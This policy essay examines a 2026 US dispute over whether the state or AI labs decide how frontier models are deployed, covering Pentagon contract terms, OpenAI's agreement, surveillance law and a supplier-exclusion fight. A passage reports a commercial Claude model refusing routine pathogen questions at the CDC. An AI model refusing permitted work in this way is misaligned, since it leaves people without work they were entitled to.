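# The sovereign AI doctrine in US policy: should the state have the final say over how frontier AI is deployed?

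## What "sovereign AI" means in this dispute

The sovereign AI doctrine is the view that the state should have the final say over who may use the most capable AI models, for what, and from what date, even when the company that built a model objects. It became a practical matter in the United States in 2026. Early that year, the Department of War (the name the Defense Department, or Pentagon, has used since September 2025) clashed with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms that ruled out certain military uses of its model, Claude. In June, the US government caused two newer Anthropic models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

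The first quarrel was about what a buyer may do with a product, and the second was about whether a product could stay on the market. Commentators used the word "sovereignty" for both, although it usually means something else in AI policy.

### Two senses of the phrase

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines its subject as "supreme authority within a territory". The sovereign outranks every other authority inside its borders and has the right to govern without outside interference. "Sovereign AI" has roughly the same two senses, one internal and one external.

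Most people use "sovereign AI" in an external sense, to mean that a country can build or host AI for itself without fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum of strategies that give a country more room to make its own decisions about AI. They conclude that almost no country can be independent at every layer, from minerals and chips up to applications. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls this full independence "strong" sovereignty and uses "weak" sovereignty for cases where trusted allies control some of the layers.

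The Trump administration has taken two public positions on sovereign AI in this sense, and they are in tension. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a summit in New Delhi that "real AI sovereignty" means infrastructure, data, models and policies within a country's borders and under its control. His speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), recommends American technology as the way to get there. An analysis in Lawfare cautions that, under the science office's offer, the advanced chips, leading models and underlying cloud would remain American or under American control. Four months after the speech, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that countries which each rebuild the same technology at home will end up with undersized copies of last year's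 product. He would rather they invent new things among allies, which he calls "innovation sovereignty". Both men were discussing what other countries should do, and neither addressed whether an American AI company must follow the US government's orders.

That question concerns the internal sense, the state's authority over AI companies on its own soil, which is the relevant sense here. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, Fried discusses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic under the heading "Corporate vs. State Sovereignty". Fried sees the issue as who ultimately controls national security capabilities that private companies develop and run. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* calls for federal agencies to demonstrate that they, not the vendor, "hold the operational keys".

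This stretches the phrase, but others had already used it loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) compares defining the term to nailing jelly to a wall. It reports that France and Brazil are building up regulatory oversight in the name of AI sovereignty, while private firms use the term for running AI on their own premises without depending on a vendor. The Examiner's demand closely resembles the firms' usage, except that it applies to a government agency instead of a firm.

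A country can have a secure supply of AI and still be unsure of its control over the companies that provide it. Michael Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 percent, so Americans have little reason to worry about depending on a foreign supplier. The US government can clash with domestic AI companies because the country has them. Most other countries, Froman points out, are still trying to secure any access to commercial-grade AI.

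The two senses conflicted once, in June, when the Commerce Department used its authority over a domestic company and foreign customers lost access. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that weekend that "it is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

### A doctrine without a document

"Sovereign AI doctrine" is a label for a position. No US statute, executive order or official speech is known to set out such a doctrine, and no author is known to have used that exact phrase. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists its AI orders under titles such as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", which is the June 2026 order. The closest wording comes from opinion writers and the trade press. Besides the Examiner's piece, a Fox News op-ed calls for "sovereign AI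 capacity inside government". Saleem, in *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*, applied the term "sovereign AI" to agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major models before release.

So one has to piece the doctrine together from what officials said and did. Probably the clearest statement is one Froman quotes from Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, who wrote in February that the department would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. On releases, the evidence is mostly what officials did. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a newsletter essay, counts Kratsios's and Helberg's arguments as two theories and the Commerce Department's June order as a third, a theory the department put into practice without publishing it.

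Inferring a doctrine from government acts risks giving them a coherence they may not have had. The same essay concedes that Commerce may have just wanted the two models offline and given little thought to foreigners. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that people who invoke safety to justify centralized management raise the risk of "tyrannical control". That warning would be odd from an administration with a settled belief in state command of AI. It seems safer to treat the doctrine as a position that some officials took on some occasions, and to ask each time how far they took it.

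### From the lab to the official's desk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called labs. A lab can limit what people do with its model in two ways.

One is a usage policy, meaning contract terms that forbid certain uses. Anthropic wanted to keep such terms in its Pentagon agreement, forbidding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A usage policy does not itself block a forbidden use. The lab has to learn of a breach before it can complain, sue or withdraw the service.

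The other way is to build safeguards, which include training the model to refuse certain requests and using monitoring to detect or block them. Fried gives the example of Fable 5, one of the two models that became unavailable in June. It is a public variant of the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic restricted its ability to attack computer systems. Safeguards act on each request as it arrives, regardless of what the contract permits.

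Press accounts of the Anthropic dispute often blur the contract's terms with the model's trained behavior. UnHerd described an ultimatum to sign away "safety filters", which suggests a technical change to the model, while defense reporters described a fight over contract language. The distinction matters because new contract terms do not retrain a model, so a department could get every term it wants and still receive a model that declines the task.

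How much control a lab keeps over its model also depends on how the model reaches government users. For everyday work, the Pentagon runs a portal called GenAI.mil, which it planned to open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Google's Gemini came first and that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined it on August 31, 2026. These are government versions, and each had to be authorized at Impact Level 5, the highest level for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

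*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that suppliers and deployment methods can differ for classified work, where some personnel use frontier models inside Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir. An analyst using Maven may therefore depend on a lab she has no direct dealings with. The department can also bypass the lab almost entirely by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that it has already deployed dozens of them. A lab cannot cut off access to a model that users run on their own machines, and those users can retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

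### Four ways to claim the last word

"The state should decide" can mean at least four things, depending on the role in which the state is acting.

As a customer, the state claims the right to decide how it uses what it buys. The Pentagon made this claim to Anthropic when it insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". On its own, the claim is modest, because it covers only the government's own use and a lab that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.

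A state acting as gatekeeper decides what a lab may release and to whom, including customers who have nothing to do with the government. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration was dictating by July 2026 which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but export controls on Anthropic's models followed within days. Critics called these controls de facto licensing.

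The state acts as commander when it compels a lab to supply or alter a model, or takes over the work itself. The lab can no longer refuse, as it could if the state were a customer. Froman reports that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. He thought this would let the government "effectively commandeer Claude". UnHerd called the idea a form of digital nationalization. Under the Fox News op-ed's proposal, the government would own its core defense algorithms from the start. It would not need to compel anyone, but it would have to build the algorithms itself.

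The last claimant is the lawmaker, who sets general rules for every lab in advance. At least one lab supports this claim. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* gives a reason to want such rules: labs already regulate quietly, because the engineers who decide what a model will refuse are writing their own ideas of right and wrong use into it.

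A person can accept one of these claims and reject another without contradiction. Suppose a lab called Larkspur has sold the Navy a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The contract forbids using the model to break into other people's networks, which the Navy now wants to do. Larkspur also plans to sell a stronger model to the public next month, and the Commerce Department wants to stop the sale. A retired naval officer might say that the Navy should choose its own tools and methods because it answers for its operations, but that Commerce has no right to block a public sale unless a statute authorizes it. The head of computer security at a hospital might say that the government should be able to stop a release because strangers bear the risk, but that any seller may turn down work it thinks wrong. Both might object if the president ordered Larkspur to train a version that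 never refuses.

### Which part of the state?

The US government is made up of at least five kinds of institution, and in 2026 they often pursued different aims. The officer and her daughter have both been talking as if it were one person.

A department can fail to carry out the president's decisions, and the White House can seek influence within a department. Three times in 2026, President Trump approved a crackdown on companies suspected of funneling Nvidia's AI chips to China, but his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had still not carried it out by November, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and safety, were asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be independent. If "the state" has the final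 say over a release, it matters whether that means the center's engineers, the secretary above them or the president's staff.

Congress writes the statutes that all of them rely on, but so far it has left many gaps in the law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, developers must expect that the executive can suspend their flagship products with little notice. The courts can overrule a department, as a federal district judge did in August 2026 by holding the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic illegal. States also pass their own laws. AI Policy Daily reports that New York has begun to register AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

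In political theory, no single official is automatically sovereign. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist, thought sovereignty had to reside in one individual, but later thinkers placed it elsewhere, such as in a people who rule through a constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates supremacy with the US Constitution, which stands above the government of Pennsylvania, and says the same quality distinguishes a sovereign from a police chief or a corporate executive. On that account, neither Anthropic's chief executive nor the secretary of war is sovereign.

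Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, built his February column around this ambiguity. He asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can constrain its use of what could be a decisive military technology. The Pentagon's answer, he writes, is no. He then asks whether "we, the people" can remain sovereign if the government deploys those same models without restraint. "Sovereign" refers to the government in the first question and to the citizens who lend it their power in the second, so someone who sides with the Pentagon on the first must still answer the second. A company's contract could restrain the state, but so could a statute or a court order. Froman wrote in February that the country had no domestic regulatory framework for any of this, and that officials and executives were improvising.

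## The state as customer: the any lawful use clause

Software usually comes with the seller's terms, which can forbid things the law allows. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government can use a model for anything the law permits, so an official who is unsure whether a request is allowed consults the department's lawyers instead of the vendor's usage policy.

In practice, an any lawful use clause often permits whatever the department's lawyers consider lawful. Suppose a military office wants to use a model in a way that no court has considered. If the usage policy explicitly forbids that use, the office knows it is not allowed. Under an any lawful use clause, the general counsel decides, perhaps on classified facts and in an opinion that no outsider will read. A judge could disagree later, but only if someone with a right to sue finds out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013),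 the Supreme Court held that people who feared secret surveillance could not sue because they could not show that the government was monitoring them.

### From a platform deal to a department-wide rule

The Pentagon first used Claude on narrower terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what changed, and presents most of the history as undisputed fact. The Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, under a usage policy that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Department then told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the Department, its contractors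 and its subcontractors.

The demand therefore came before the written policy, which is in an AI strategy memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the Department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". These instructions do not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth's general argument was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

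By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating for a month. In early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the answer outraged Michael. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

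Still, the phone call understandably alarmed him. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an exception that depends on someone at the company answering the phone is little use during a missile attack.

In the emails from January onward, Amodei and Michael restate their positions. On January 15 Amodei explained his proposed limits at length and wrote that they came from knowledge of the models, "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise. Michael called guardrails of this kind "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles" (Dellinger, 2026, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*). On February 15 Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, and he opened his email by suggesting that some of Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *Anthropic and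 Dario Amodei*).

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", or the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk or possibly compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act.

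On February 26 Amodei told Michael that the Department's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and he said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

Drafting continued anyway, and on March 4 Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had nearly reached a deal. Either the Department was willing to accept some limit, or Michael thought Anthropic had almost given up its own limits. Neither reading fits easily with the public rhetoric, in which Anthropic was accused of trying to take over military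 decisions and the Department of trying to abolish all restraint.

### What each side would accept

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to drop all but two of the remaining restrictions. It kept the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and the one on mass surveillance of Americans because it thought the law had not caught up with such surveillance.

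Michael complained to Pirate Wires that leaks about the talks focused only on these two frightening-sounding subjects, although the sides had discussed many others. The leaks may have focused on them simply because they were the two restrictions Anthropic refused to drop, rather than as part of a publicity campaign.

The state's claim as a customer was undisputed if it means only that the state may take its business elsewhere. Anthropic did not claim that the Department had to buy from it. Anthropic wrote in its February 26 statement that it would prefer to keep serving with "our two requested safeguards in place", but would otherwise help the Department move to another provider. The court also treated the Department's freedom to choose its AI vendor as undisputed.

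The Department wanted more than that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that Michael argued the government, not individual tech firms, should have the final say over how the technology is used. In his memorandum supporting the designation, he objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth, announcing the designation, demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. On this view, a vendor's ban on something the Department never intends to do would be as unacceptable as a ban on something it does every day, because either would let a private company set a military rule.

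"Veto" is a strong word for a term that both parties read before they sign. A supplier that sells the army trucks on condition that nobody arms them does not control the army's operations. The Department has a better argument where the terms are vague. Someone has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being "autonomous", and doubtful cases may arise in the middle of an operation. Michael told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, so a contract that relied on that distinction would invite similar disputes. If the vendor had the right to interpret its own terms, it would then have some say over operations, even if it had not intended to.

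### A contract term is not a refusal

Anthropic, however, could press its interpretation only by complaining. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for the Department's work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the Department uses the model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Once a contractor or the Department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

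An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 shows the other kind of limit. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, built for the general public, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Labs train commercial models to be wary of questions about dangerous pathogens, but such questions are routine at a disease agency. No contract ruled out what the CDC had asked to do. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in the litigation, but the court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

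An "any lawful use" clause would not have helped the CDC, because signing one does not change the model. Likewise, the two contractual restrictions would have stayed in force even if Claude had never refused a request. Fortune (2026) reported during the dispute that Anthropic restricted both uses through contract terms and through safeguards built into its models. That description fits the commercial product better than Claude Gov, the version the Department had. Claude Gov keeps some trained behavior, so it might decline a request that the contract allows, but the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy.

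### OpenAI's bargain

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main terms and announces three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two match Anthropic's. However, the contract begins with the Department's formula, which lets it use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limits that follow mostly refer back to existing rules. For example, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

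OpenAI relied on engineering for the rest of its protection. Its models run only in the cloud, it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the training and filters around the model, and its engineers with security clearances work with the users. OpenAI says this setup lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, it has a kind of control that Anthropic lacked, and an official worried about a vendor interfering in operations should find OpenAI's arrangement more troubling than Anthropic's. The Department accepted it within hours of breaking with Anthropic, which suggests that it cared much more at the time about who writes the rules than about who runs the filters.

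The Department did care about refusals, though. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that would have had OpenAI refine "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was the Department's draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Department now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Department wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

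OpenAI responded to public criticism within days. On March 2 it announced added language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans in the United States. The added language also records the Department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate" tracking, even with "commercially acquired" personal data. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

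Other parts of the deal remain hard to judge from outside. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the February 27 document lets OpenAI's engineers deploy to combatant commands, and that the government had redacted the document's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about those companies.

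On May 1 the Department announced agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), to put their technology on classified systems. Hegseth could truthfully say that other vendors were available, but it was unclear whether they had all accepted the same terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the Department in July that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". OpenAI's published contract text contains the words "all lawful purposes" but still attaches conditions.

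### The civilian version

Civilian agencies came close to getting a broader clause than the Pentagon's. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, released a draft titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given agencies an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

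The next sentence of the draft narrowed that requirement by ruling out any reading that would force a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would presumably have had to switch off the filters and instructions it had added on top of the model, but could have kept refusals the model learned in training. This distinction is difficult to apply because a person whose request Claude has just declined cannot easily tell whether the refusal came from training or from those added layers.

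Industry objected, and in June GSA published a narrower version for comment. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new license would cover only the purposes and scope of work in each contract and the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. A civilian agency would then have to name its uses in advance, much as an ordinary customer does. In the same year that the Pentagon treated "any lawful use" as a matter of principle, the government's main civilian buyer proposed it and then narrowed it, so the demand looks more like a Department of War position than a settled view of the US government.

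### A million location trails

How much the clause gives the government depends on what the law allows. Amodei told Michael that "all lawful uses" was unacceptable because US law permits some domestic surveillance, a point that The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) also draws from the emails. OpenAI reported that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. Both statements can be true, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition and the law uses other names for much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

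A defense intelligence office might buy a year of location records from a data broker, drawn from apps on the phones of a million Americans. It might then ask a model to write a profile of each phone's owner.

The government considers the purchase itself legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But the government had demanded the records in that case, and the Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to buy them on the open market. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercially available data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 stops phone and internet providers from simply handing customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover a broker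 who gets the data from a weather app. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but it died in the Senate.

More rules apply to storing and searching the records. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, lets agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures approved by the attorney general. The Pentagon's procedures, in a 2016 manual, count anything the public can buy as "publicly available". They also require an authorized intelligence purpose, limit how long an office may keep the data and forbid collection solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. An agency may be stricter in practice. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2021 that it kept Americans' location records separate and had permitted staff to search them only five times in two and a half years. Profiling all million people would be a drastic change from that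 practice, but an agency can relax limits it set for itself.

The law regulates the profiling least. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is soon identifiable. A model can then infer the person's employer, church, clinic and friends. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to give public notice of files they retrieve by a person's name, and it restricts records of how people exercise First Amendment rights, which would include church attendance. But the Act has exceptions, and agencies can exempt classified files from several of its requirements.

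The Constitution might offer more protection. Five justices suggested in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that long-term tracking can amount to a search even when each trip took place in public, and a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Baltimore's aerial surveillance program in 2021. In both cases, the government gathered the data itself. It is debatable whether the same reasoning covers purchased records that a model has pieced together, and under an any lawful use clause, the agency's own lawyers would be the first to argue the question.

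How the office uses the profiles also matters. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts using the military to enforce civilian law, though the military may pass some information to the police. If a prosecutor relied on a profile in court, the defendant could challenge it and a judge might finally rule. But if officials used the profiles only to decide whom to watch, the million people would probably never know.

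The argument that surveillance law lags behind AI applies mainly to the profiling. If a human analyst needed an hour per person, a million profiles would take about 500 working years. No agency would attempt that, so nobody had much reason to pass a law against it. Justice Samuel Alito similarly observed in *Jones* that the greatest protections of privacy used to be practical. A model removes the practical limit without changing the law. Amodei told the Department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and Fortune reports his example of individually harmless location records, browsing histories and social ties being combined into a portrait of anyone's life. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), raised the same concern in a brief to a federal appeals court about how much data the Department and other agencies already collect.

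The 2024 House vote suggests that many members of Congress also see a gap in the law. This does not mean that a vendor should fill the gap, and Amodei did not present that as a lasting answer. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress needs to set the guardrails.

The dispute also had practical stakes. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the strongly partisan magazine The New American, quotes Michael as saying on a podcast that Anthropic did not want the Department to "bulk collect public information on people" with its system. If the quotation is accurate, the two sides were arguing about something very like the million location trails.

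OpenAI's March amendment appears to forbid the example outright, since the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. If buying and analyzing such data is lawful, the Department accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit it had told Anthropic no vendor could impose. The Department could reply that the amendment only restates the law, because it opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws," but in that case OpenAI gained little from it. The amendment reads more naturally as an added limit, since it names commercially acquired data specifically. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for a program that targets foreigners and incidentally collects data on Americans.

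### Weapons under a policy the buyer can rewrite

"Lawful" gives even less guidance on autonomous weapons, because the most specific restraint is the Department's own policy. The law of war requires an attacker using any weapon to distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. No known US statute bans a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI's contract cites the version of January 25, 2023. Under that version, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and some supervised defensive systems are exempt.

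OpenAI's contract bars the use of its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". If policy requires only appropriate human judgment, and the Department decides how much is appropriate, the ban may apply in few cases.

The policy can also change without a vote in Congress. In the January memorandum, the Department of War ordered its AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. A directive is not set by statute, so it falls within that power, although the memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael has since said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk.

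OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, addressed that claim within days. The published wording only partly supports the claim. The sentence about testing and verification gives the directive's date, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. A government lawyer could reasonably read that as the policy in force on the day of use.

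The cloud-only deployment may protect OpenAI's red line better than the text does. A drone that has to work without a network connection cannot rely on a model in a data center. But that model could still choose targets and send them to weapons over a network, which is closer to how a national missile defense might work. SecurityWeek traces the quarrel over autonomous weapons to a debate about one such system, President Trump's planned Golden Dome.

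## Excluding a supplier: the Anthropic cases

When Anthropic turned down the "any lawful use" clause, the Department of War could have ended their agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, and bought from a competitor. President Trump and Secretary Hegseth went much further, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly every claim in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department in September. Both rulings can stand because the courts reviewed actions under different statutes.

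### What a government can do to a supplier

The government's mildest response to a supplier's refusal is to stop buying from it. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, much like a private business, may generally choose whom it deals with.

A government can also exclude the supplier's product from its systems. This affects other companies, because an agency that distrusts a product will not want its contractors using it on the agency's work. A harsher measure is to bar contractors from doing any business with the supplier, even business unrelated to the government. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it puts pressure on the target through its customers and partners.

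A hypothetical company writes radar software for the Navy and also sells equipment online to boat owners. Its programmers use Claude to write the radar code, and a chatbot built on Claude answers shoppers' questions. If the Navy only stops buying Claude for its own staff, the company can keep using Claude for both. If the Department excludes Claude from its supply chain, the programmers need another tool for the radar code. Under a secondary boycott, the company would also have to replace the chatbot or give up its Navy work.

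### From the posts to the formal notice

In a social media post on February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them, including the Department of War, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. The order was formally a refusal to buy, but the president made that decision for agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

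Hegseth went further in his own post announcing the designation. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" and that the decision was "final".

Agencies began to comply before the Department had made a formal finding. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform that day, and on Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Someone at the State Department told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lawyers were unsure what Hegseth had actually done. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* observed that his post sounded final but there was no sign the Department had put the designation into effect.

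Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, gave the justification in a four-page memorandum on Monday, March 2. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat". In his account, the company's contract demands raised the risk, and it rose further when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations, and he warned that the company might disable the model or change its behavior during combat.

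Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Anthropic received notice that it was a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Department's chief information officer then told every part of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts. Lin dates that order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

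The formal notice was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Government lawyers later said that the designation under the older statute, Section 3252, excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. It would not have affected the boat shop's chatbot. But a contractor reading both in March could not safely assume that the narrower version applied, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn the post by late August.

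### "An adversary" and "any person"

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, or FASCSA, followed in 2018 and applies to federal agencies generally. Both statutes let an agency exclude a source that poses a "supply chain risk", but define the term differently.

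| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
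| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the information on them |
| Warning before exclusion | The agency must explain itself to Congress, but need not warn the supplier | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

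Two of these differences help the government when it uses FASCSA against an American company. "Any person" plainly includes a domestic firm with no hostile ties, which is harder to call "an adversary". "Manipulate" can also be neutral, unlike "subvert".

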